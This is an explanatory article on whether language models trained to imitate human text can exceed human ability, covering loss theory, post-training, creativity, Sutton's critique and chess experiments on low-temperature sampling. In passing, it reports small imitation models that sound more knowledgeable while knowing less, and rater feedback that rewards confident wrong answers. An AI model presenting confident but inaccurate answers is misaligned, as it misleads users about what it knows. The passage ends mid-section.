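# Out-of-Distribution Prediction, Creative Reasoning and the Limits of Imitation in Language Models

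## How language models are trained and what counts as out of distribution

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first set these numbers by training the network to predict text that people wrote. Some researchers argue that a system that learned by copying people should therefore stay near human ability, fail on problems unlike its training text, and seldom produce an idea that is both new and good. This argument is hard to assess without knowing how a given system was trained and in what respect a problem is "unlike" the training text.

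### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the first stage, the network works through a very large body of mostly human-written text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After "The kettle is on the", for example, the network might give "stove" a probability of 0.6, "table" 0.2 and "counter" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.1 over the many thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary. If the next token in the text is "stove", the training software adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make "stove" more probable in that context.

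The quantity that the software pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T and parameters θ, it is

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over every position in the text. With natural logarithms, if the next token is "stove", a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51 at that position, a probability of 0.06 gives 2.81, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3.

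A network minimizes its average loss over a corpus by matching the frequencies in the text. If writers continue "The kettle is on the" with "stove" six times in ten and "table" twice in ten, the average loss is lowest when the network gives those words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The expected loss is the sum of the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce only the divergence. The loss doesn't measure whether a sentence is true or well argued, so a common mistake gets a probability that matches its frequency. This is imitation in the strict sense, because the network learns to produce what a demonstrator would produce, with no separate signal for whether it was good.

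To generate text, software draws one token from the same probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token, with higher values spreading the choice more widely.

### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use. It may continue a question with more questions, because many web pages list questions one after another. Everything developers do to the model after pretraining is called post-training. They usually start by fine-tuning it on requests paired with good answers. The loss is still cross-entropy, now computed on the answers, so the model is still learning by imitation, but from better-chosen demonstrators. OpenAI's InstructGPT added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's preferences among the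 model's answers. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of the field, traces the development from InstructGPT to ChatGPT in November 2022.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with an automatic verifier, such as a set of unit tests, a game score or the proof checker Lean. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out intermediate reasoning (its chain of thought) before each answer. The verifier marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The model can therefore learn reasoning that no person has written. The boundary between this method and imitation is blurry, though. In one common variant, developers sample many solutions from the model, discard those with wrong answers, and fine-tune it on the rest with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This is the same loss used in imitation learning, but the examples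 are the model's own solutions that passed the verifier.

The last stage is use, when the model rarely works alone. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls, so that it can run code, look at the error message and try again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the company's September 2026 model, describes a harness called Codex in which the model keeps notes as its context window (the text it can take in at once) fills up, and can search what came earlier. A harness can help a great deal, but how much depends on the model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a persistent file for notes improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Newer models can also need less help from a harness. Earlier Claude models needed an elaborate one to play Pokémon,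 while Fable 5 finished a game from raw screenshots.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. On SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering of software without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 88.0% on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, so its failures must cluster on particular tasks where retrying rarely helps. In ordinary use, extra attempts help only if a person or a verifier can tell which one is correct.

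The leading systems of 2026 have gone through all of these stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on diverse datasets, followed by reinforcement learning that teaches the company's reasoning models to try different strategies and catch their own mistakes. The training data are no longer purely human either. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 lists synthetic data alongside text from the internet and other public and private datasets. By mid-2026, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, developers were evaluating their flagship models mainly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, so the evaluations tested the model and its harness together. A result about next-token prediction is therefore a result about base models, and applying it to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 requires a further argument that it still holds after the later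 stages.

### Out of which distribution, and in what respect

The term "out of distribution" comes from statistics. Training data can be thought of as draws from a distribution over pairs of an input x and its right answer y. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, factors this distribution as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) and classifies shifts by which factor differs at test time. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. In label shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. For example, "it doesn't run" is negative in a review of software but positive in a review of mascara. In full shift, both change.

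For language models, it helps to specify how the test data differ from the training data. The mildest difference is in wording. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tests a small model trained only on TinyStories, a corpus of stories generated by GPT-4. In the test stories, some of the words contain a single typo. TinyStories has practically no misspellings, so a typo is out of distribution for that model, though it is ordinary text for a model pretrained on the open web.

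A test can use familiar materials but change the rules, as in a card game where the lowest card now wins. Its examples can also differ in length from the training data. For instance, researchers sometimes reserve all the long sentences in a translation corpus for testing. Or the test can require a new combination of skills that the model learned separately. Success at this is called compositional generalisation.

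Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested new combinations of familiar operations in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using small models trained from scratch on strings of letters. One operation, rotate, moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another, shift, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Some models were trained on rotate-then-rotate, rotate-then-shift and shift-then-rotate, then tested on shift-then-shift, a new pairing of operations they had already seen. Others were trained only on rotate-then-rotate and given the same test, which made the whole task new. The models reproduced the full chain of steps every time on familiar sequences, 0.01% of the time on the new pairing, and never on the new task.

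Those toy models were trained only on letter strings, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. A follow-up experiment is more informative about what counts as out of distribution. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a tiny portion of the unseen kind of example, about 0.015%, the models quickly began to generalise. It would be very hard to rule out a trace that small in a web-sized corpus.

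Zhao and colleagues also try to measure shift with a single number, Δ. It is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any one set of cases. They bound the expected test loss by the training loss, plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks as training examples accumulate, where B is the largest possible loss. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is at least B, so it rules out no possible loss. Δ also doesn't always reflect how much the test cases differ from the training cases. If every training string has at most four letters, Δ is 1, its maximum, whether the test strings all have five letters or all have five hundred. Reporting Δ is therefore no substitute for describing what changed.

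A claim that a test is out of distribution should also specify which training data the test differs from, since a problem may be missing from the fine-tuning set but common in the pretraining corpus. Outsiders usually cannot check the corpus because developers seldom publish it. Hupkes and colleagues use the label "assumed shift" for studies that presume a difference without verifying it. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, faces the same problem, because the boundary between inside and outside the distribution is ill-defined when training data come from the open world. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds dialects, software interfaces, laws, tools and the scoring rule to the list of things that can shift, and a change in the scoring rule can by itself lower a model's score.

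The term "out of distribution" means very little unless we specify how much detail we use to describe a problem. Almost any new problem is out of distribution if described in enough detail and in distribution if described generally enough. A new board game has rules that nobody has played by before, but it also has dice, turns and a way to win, as many older games do.

### Three kinds of creativity

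"New idea" also needs defining, and the usual starting point is a typology from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Her *Creativity in a Nutshell* defines a creative idea or object as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and describes three ways of producing one. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something unnoticed within an accepted style of thinking, or "conceptual space", while following its rules. A new limerick is a small example. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

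The standard example of transformation is benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé had to give up the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms to propose that benzene is a ring. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, concedes that what counts as transformation is not clear-cut, because any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that the old rules excluded, and someone has to judge whether the change was deep. Boden also thought that combination, the easiest kind of creativity for people, was the hardest for computers. Programs could easily produce combinations, but discarding the worthless ones took worldly knowledge that no program had in 2009. Pretraining has since given language models much of that knowledge.

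Creativity and distribution shift meet in Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, who turned Boden's typology into three sorts of mathematics test:

- For exploration, a model trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon and then faces a dodecagon.
- For composition, it trains on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and, separately, on the roots of polynomials, and must then find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. (It is x² + 1.)
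- For transformation, it trains on counting five-letter words from a small stock of letters, where working through the cases is enough. The test asks for words of length n from three letters with n − 1 copies of each. Casework now gets out of hand, but one can count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use a single letter throughout.

The *OMEGA* tests match Boden's types of creativity only loosely in places. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) finds that combinational creativity and compositional generalisation overlap largely but not completely, because blending two ideas into one requires abstraction that recombining known parts does not. The difference is larger for transformation. Overcounting and then subtracting is a textbook method, so a model that switches to it has changed its strategy, whereas Kekulé changed what chemists would accept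 as a molecule. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) is closer to Boden, using "transformation" only for reasoning that changes the rules or assumptions that determine which solutions are allowed. A high score on the third *OMEGA* test would therefore be only weak evidence of transformation, though it would be good evidence that a model is flexible.

Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and thinks the first kind is the one psychology must explain. In language models, the first kind is harder to establish, because "new to the model" means absent from training data that outsiders cannot inspect. It is easier to confirm that a proof is new in history.

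As of December 2026, AI systems have produced proofs that settle questions mathematicians had left open for decades. GPT-6 Astra improved a bound on large gaps between primes, in a term that OpenAI notes had not changed in more than 80 years. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports two solved problems in black hole physics. Yet *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many errors in simple situations, such as answers that change when someone rewords the question. Many of these cases involve models that are now old, but in November 2026 leading systems still got some of the questions wrong in Humanity's First Exam, which people find easy. The argument from imitation predicts such errors, but it does not obviously predict the proofs.

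## The argument that imitation stops near the human level

The argument from imitation starts with a mathematical fact about the pretraining loss, and people draw quite different conclusions from it. Some use it for forecasting. Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, expected base models to end up near human performance because they emulate human outputs. Others use it to judge danger. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

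1. The pretraining loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match those of human text.
2. Training brings the network close to that optimum.
3. People use the network by sampling from those probabilities as they stand.
4. Human text displays no ability that its writers lacked.
5. No later stage of training or use adds a separate signal of which outputs are good.

If all five hold, the model writes about as well as people do and no better.

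### Why the best predictor reproduces its writers

The claim about the loss is a theorem, and the proof is short. Let p(x | c) be the probability that a human writer continues the context c with the token x, and let q(x | c) be the network's probability for the same token. The expected loss in that context is

H(p, q) = −Σₓ p(x | c) log q(x | c)

Adding and subtracting log p splits the loss into two parts:

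H(p, q) = −Σₓ p(x | c) log p(x | c) + Σₓ p(x | c) log [p(x | c) / q(x | c)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here H(p) is the entropy of human text, and training can reduce only the divergence, which is never negative. Flipping the fraction inside the logarithm gives −KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p). The logarithm is concave, so this sum is at most log Σ p·(q/p), which is at most log 1, or zero. The divergence is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only when q = p.

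The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. A network that matches people's probabilities for every next token therefore also matches their probabilities for whole essays and proofs. Sampling from it is the same as drawing at random from what people would write, including their mistakes.

Suppose 70% of writers answer a question correctly and the other 30% all make the same mistake. A network that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.61. A more accurate network that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an expected loss of 1.39. Pretraining would push the second network towards the human error rate.

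However, the theorem does not establish whether a network will do well on a truly new kind of problem. The total loss weights each context by how often it occurs in human text. A context that never occurs has no weight, so two networks with exactly the same loss can behave quite differently in it. How well a network does there depends on how it generalises from the contexts it was trained on.

### Four different caps

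"Human level" could mean the level of the average writer. That cap would follow if the prompt revealed nothing about who was writing, but most prompts reveal a lot. Human text is a mixture of many writers w:

p(x | c) = Σ_w p(w | c) · p(x | w, c)

This version of the cap is the easiest to reject, because the context changes the weights p(w | c). Nearly all the weight falls on number theorists after the opening lines of a research article on number theory, and on other people after a forum post full of spelling mistakes. So a perfect imitator would write like an expert when the context suggests one, and would answer a carelessly worded question worse than a carefully worded one.

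A more plausible cap is the skill of the best writer. If q equals p exactly, every text that the network generates is one that some person might have written in that context, so no single text should show more skill than the most skilled writer would have shown. This version needs all five premises. It assumes that text is sampled from the unmodified probabilities, and sampling at a low temperature changes the result. It is also doubtful that text displays only its writers' abilities, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Even if the cap holds for each text, it doesn't hold for the whole collection. A perfect imitator would write expertly about contract law, enzyme kinetics and Byzantine history in forty languages, which no person does. Cotton-Barratt similarly describes language models as emulating humanity's collective intelligence, not that of individuals.

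Writing about base models as they stood in late 2023, Cotton-Barratt argues that models improved from GPT-2 to GPT-4 largely by emulating human writing better, and that this source of improvement runs out somewhere near peak human performance. It would therefore be a mistake to extend the trend far beyond that level. This is a weaker claim than a hard cap, because fine-tuning a model to succeed at a task, or building software around it, could still improve its performance further, though perhaps more slowly.

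In a third version of the argument, the limit is what humanity already knows. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that existing human data cannot capture new theorems and scientific breakthroughs because these lie beyond current human understanding. In their example, an agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without such contact with the world, they argue, an agent would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

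This version also assumes that a network can produce only what its corpus contains, which doesn't follow from the theorem. The corpus is a finite sample from p, which covers everything people might write, including things nobody has written yet. Mathematicians prove new theorems, so p gives some probability to new proofs. A perfect imitator of mathematicians would prove new theorems about as often as they do, and a million copies of it would prove a great many. Silver and Sutton's history supports the narrower claim that an imitator without access to new observations would lack something that helped physicists move beyond Newton.

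A thought experiment from an online debate about imitation learning supposes that nobody has ever played Go. Imitation would be a hopeless way to build a Go program, because there would be no games to copy, but a program could still become an expert by playing against itself. This seems to support the view that imitation is capped at existing knowledge. However, a perfect imitator that had read the rules would play like a human beginner. Human beginners improve over months of practice, so a sufficiently faithful imitation of one would improve as well.

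Real networks may not be able to imitate that faithfully. A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed, and in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes doubts that notes in a context window can replace changing them. So the thought experiment is better evidence for a fourth version of the cap, in which imitation is limited because it includes no process for improving on the data.

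This fourth version sets no particular level. A base model might sometimes write something better than any person would, but its training would not favour that output over worse ones. The claim needs only the premises that pretraining rewards only a match with human text and that no later stage adds a signal of quality. It does not require the network to be near the optimum or human text to be limited. I think this makes it the most secure of the four versions for a base model used on its own, but it is the least secure for the leading systems of 2026, because their developers added such a signal.

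### When one model copies another

The premise that training brings the network close to its demonstrator can fail badly in practice. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the copies seemed to come close to ChatGPT at very little cost. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this impression in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

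Models trained to imitate ChatGPT looked good at first, as crowd workers rated about 70% of their outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the largest base model's score fell from 20% to 15% after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The training had reduced the model's knowledge while making it sound more knowledgeable. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation model did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 83% of the time when it answered again.

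The team then made about 6,000 synthetic examples resembling Natural Questions and fine-tuned the same base model on those alone, which raised its score to 27%. Imitation helped on tasks that the training examples covered and did little or nothing for other tasks. Using a larger base model improved results across the tests, but adding more of the broad imitation data did not.

The teacher in this experiment was much stronger than the student, so the student was held back by the narrow coverage of the imitation data, not by the teacher's ability. Gudibande and colleagues point out that such data might amount to a thousandth of what a model sees in pretraining, and they think that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied set. Their result is therefore poor evidence about imitation on the scale of pretraining, and it concerns small models from 2023. It is better evidence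 about human judges, who preferred answers with the style of a good answer when they lacked special knowledge or time to check.

### Sutton on discovery

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, makes the best-known argument that imitation lacks a way to improve. In June 2026 he recorded a speech, "AI Creativity and Discovery", for a workshop on AI and science. According to The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), his central claim, which he called "new and possibly controversial", is that generative AI trained by supervised learning (training on examples of the desired output) cannot make genuinely new discoveries. He applies this claim to every large language model and to image and video generators.

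The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that in the speech, Sutton applies an old joke about research to much of generative AI. The joke is that the work is both novel and good, but the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. When a model's output is good, the credit usually belongs to the texts or images it learned from. When the output is new, it departs from that material, and the model cannot distinguish valuable departures from worthless ones. People call these departures hallucinations when they occur in answers to factual questions. Sutton grants that imitation is often all people want, since a summary should not contain new facts, and a cheap or fast copy of something useful is also useful.

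To discover something, on this account, a system has to produce different options (variation), test them (evaluation), and keep and build on the ones that work (selective retention). The psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as blind variation and selective retention in 1960, and Sutton finds the same pattern in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning. Generative models produce plenty of variation because they sample at random. Without evaluation, however, nothing selects the good variants, and a valuable new idea "flickers away and is lost" if nobody recognises its value.

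Evaluation can come from a person, as when someone asks an image generator for ten pictures and keeps one. It can also come from a goal that can be checked, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs. Sutton therefore exempts some systems, which he considers capable of true creativity and discovery. They include AlphaGo and other game-playing programs; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

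The last of these is hard to reconcile with the broad form of the claim, because Claude Code is a large language model in a harness that lets it run programs and read the results. The Context argues that Sutton's examples contradict the verdict on language models. The Decoder reads the claim more narrowly, as being about "ordinary" generative AI that does not evaluate its output as it runs. On that reading, a language model with a verifier, search or reinforcement learning can be part of a system that makes discoveries, so the examples are consistent with the claim. But the claim then applies to few of the systems people have in mind when they ask whether AI can discover anything.

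The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Sutton on the same issues in a 2025 interview, transcribed in *Richard Sutton*. Sutton's main complaint was that language models have no goal. He said that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, and that nothing in that framework makes one reply right and another wrong. Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, but Sutton answered that it doesn't count because predicting tokens does not influence them. He also denied that the models predict the world, since they predict what people would say rather than what will happen.

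Patel raised mathematics as a counterexample, because language models had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because finding a proof is a goal that developers can give a system, and the work resembles planning more than learning about the physical world. Sutton made this concession before the proofs of 2026, so those proofs don't refute Sutton's position, though they do show that it allows for a great deal.

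Patel and Sutton disagreed most about whether imitation is a good place to start. Patel proposed that human text gives a model reasonable first guesses, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from its successes. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a first guess has to be about some truth, and imitation doesn't define one. He added that past methods that began with human knowledge could in principle have added learning from experience later, but their developers became attached to the human knowledge, and methods that scaled better overtook them.

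The conceptual objection seems weak to me. Once developers add a verifier, there is a right answer, and the pretrained model's probabilities become guesses about it, even if they weren't before. The historical objection is more serious, but one of Sutton's own examples is evidence against it, because the system started from human data. Silver and Sutton describe how AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians, about a tenth of one percent of the eventual total, and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

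Sutton has since started a company, Oak Lab, based on the opposite view. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton had left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's podcast with Oak Lab's two founders, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because they think the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture. Sutton held the underlying view for years before he had a company to promote, so his commercial interest is a reason to treat his claims with some caution, but not to dismiss them.

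### What post-training changes

The direct reply to Sutton is that developers already do what he calls for in the speech. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model's many attempts provide variation, the verifier evaluates them, and lasting changes to the parameters provide retention.

The decomposition of the loss shows what difference this makes. Take the variant in which developers fine-tune a model on its own successful attempts. Let q(y) be the probability that the model produces attempt y, let v(y) be 1 if the attempt passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and let Z be the overall chance that an attempt passes. The successful attempts follow the distribution

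q′(y) = q(y) · v(y) / Z

The theorem about the loss still applies, but the loss is now lowest when the model matches q′ instead of the distribution of human text. In the earlier example, 70% of writers were right and 30% made a mistake. If a verifier can recognise the mistake, q′ gives the right answer every time. It therefore no longer follows that the model is capped at the level of human writers.

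If no attempt passes, Z in the formula is zero and there is nothing to retain. If one attempt in a thousand passes, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, which training can build on. Evaluation can therefore pick out rare good ideas only if the model sometimes produces them. Researchers dispute how far reinforcement learning extends the range of ideas a model can produce beyond what pretraining provided.

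Despite this reply, Sutton's claim still holds, with one correction, for a base model that someone samples once without checking the output. Such a model may well produce a good new idea, but it has no process that favours that idea over its bad ones. Even so, it can do some evaluation, because human text includes reviews, corrections and second thoughts that a model can learn to imitate. Patel observed that a model working on a mathematics problem will identify an approach as wrong and start again. Sutton replied that this makes no lasting change to the model.

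That answer points to a real weakness in how models retain what they discover. Reinforcement learning keeps what worked during training, but a released model's parameters normally stay fixed. If the model finds a clever method during a conversation, the method is lost unless a harness saves a note or the developer later trains on the result. A scientist, by contrast, remembers a discovery and uses it in later work.

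Evaluation is also much easier in some fields than in others. A proof checker can decide whether a proof is valid, but no comparable test can decide whether a theorem is worth proving or a historical explanation is illuminating. Developers often rely on human judgement for such questions. Silver and Sutton argue that this reliance puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They recommend basing rewards on the consequences of a system's actions, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured strength for a new material.

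"Impenetrable" is too strong for many cases, because people can often recognise a better argument than they could have produced. A ceiling set by raters may therefore be well above one set by writers, but it may also be below it. The crowd workers who rated the copies of ChatGPT in 2023 preferred confident answers that were wrong, and reinforcement learning on their ratings would have made the copies more confident.

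Sutton's view of the industry has softened a little as its methods have changed. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, a Chinese-language interview from July (Jin, 2026), Sutton is disappointed that the field concentrated on human data for eight years, but says that agents have made it possible again to learn from experience. Silver and Sutton had already acknowledged in 2025 that this transition might have begun inside language models, citing AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning models. These systems add learning from experience to imitation, so a counterexample to the speech would have to be a base model that produced valuable new results more often than its human sources do, with no verifier and nobody selecting the good ones.

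## How a predictor of human text can outperform its writers

The argument from imitation assumes that human text displays no ability that its writers lacked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of AI, disputed this in April 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) He argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

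Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. To write a line, someone picks 83 and 97 and multiplies them to get 8,051. A network reading from left to right gets 8,051 first, and can predict what follows only by factoring it. If the primes have a thousand digits each, the writer can still multiply them easily with a computer, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product.

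The results section of a scientific paper can also be harder to predict than to write. The writers run the experiment and report what happened. To predict the section from the pages before it, a reader needs to know something about the world that the writers may not have known until the experiment was over. News stories are similar, since a reporter only has to find out what happened that day.

These examples change what the theorem about the loss implies. The loss is lowest when the network matches the probabilities of human text. Human text almost always continues with "83" after "8,051" in such a list, so a perfect match requires factoring. The examples also answer part of Richard Sutton's complaint that language models predict what people would say rather than what will happen, because what people say in a results section depends on what happened.

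Training rewards this kind of foresight. Suppose an experiment has two possible outcomes, and a very well-read predictor could get the result right nine times in ten. At the word that reveals the result, a network that gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, while one that gives 0.9 to the likelier outcome has an average loss of 0.33. But that word is one of thousands in the paper, so this reduction is tiny compared with the total loss, and a network of limited size may reduce its loss more by learning something else.

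The essay is less convincing when it claims as "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that "being a human" isn't a fixed level of difficulty, because people also face tasks at which they could always improve. One added that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular network will reach. Even critics of the reasoning mostly accepted the essay's narrower conclusion that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

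Ilya Sutskever made a similar case in a March 2023 conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He argued that predicting text better requires a better understanding of whatever produced it. His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot, where the network has to predict the criminal's name just as the detective is about to reveal it on the last page. The novelist knew who did it, though, so the network has to infer the name from clues but doesn't have to know more than the author.

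In an interview with Patel that month, Sutskever suggested asking a sufficiently good network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but the network might extrapolate from ordinary people, because predicting them well means understanding the thoughts and feelings behind their behaviour. Sutskever expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. The approach depends on the network generalising well beyond the people in its data, and Sutskever has since become more doubtful about generalisation. In a second interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025), he said models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

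### People against small models

By 2022, small networks could beat people at predicting ordinary web text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess random passages one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29% correct. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

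The players were at a disadvantage because they hadn't studied how the software splits text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. A second experiment compared probabilities instead of single guesses, and people again did worse than small models. That result is less certain because players could choose from only eleven probabilities and some found the scoring confusing.

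At the time, people still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2, whose smallest version is about the size of GPT-Neo-125M. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to spread its probabilities over all the plausible ones. The predictor therefore uses much of its capacity on details no reader would notice. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may win such games by storing more general knowledge than people, and could still be poor at planning. A model can therefore be superhuman at its training task without being superhuman at the tasks people want it for.

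### Cancelling independent errors

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) uses a simple mathematical model to derive five mechanisms that can make a language model's answers better than its writers' answers: noise, specialization, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Noise is the best tested. People make different mistakes, so an answer that combines many people's answers can be better than a typical person's.

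A low sampling temperature does this combining. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

A low sampling temperature favours the most popular answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose 60% of writers choose the right move in a chess position and 5% choose each of eight bad moves. A perfect imitator plays the right move 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 95% of the time at 0.5, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. If 60% of writers instead share one error and the other 40% are right, the imitator's accuracy is 40% at temperature 1 and 31% at 0.5, and it falls towards zero as the temperature does.

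The right answer can be the most common one even when most writers get it wrong. For example, 20% of writers might know it while no more than 5% make any single mistake.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea with chess. They define transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its data. They first prove that this cannot happen at temperature 1 if every expert is equally likely to have written the answer to any given question. The perfect imitator f then averages the k experts, so its expected reward R is the average of theirs:

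R(f) = (1/k) · Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so any gain has to come from changing how the model samples.

Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on text records of games from the website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, which is weak amateur play. The limits for the other two were 1300 and 1500. The networks were not given the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its lower levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

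At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on data limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. This is a large gain for the first network, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent would expect to take more than 90% of the points. At temperature 1, neither network exceeded the rating limit of its training data.

To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games by the weakest network and compared the moves it would choose at different temperatures:

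| Temperature | Average chance of winning, as Stockfish estimates it | Moves that match Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average improvement is only about two percentage points, but most of it comes from a few positions where the choice of move matters a lot. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different places, so the most popular move avoids many of these mistakes.

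The network limited to 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the games with higher rating limits. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. If so, stronger amateurs share more of their mistakes, as in the second chess example above.

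This explanation fits the data, but it rests on only three networks. A network of this size, playing without being given the board position, may also be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it is trained on. Training a network on games by much stronger players would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

Lower temperatures also improved the scores of language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, so the effect isn't limited to chess. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't. Low temperatures also make a model's output less varied, which is a bigger drawback in fiction than in chess.

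### Pooling what different people know

Cunningham's second mechanism, specialization, works even at temperature 1, because people tend to write about what they know and the network can infer from the context whose answers to imitate.

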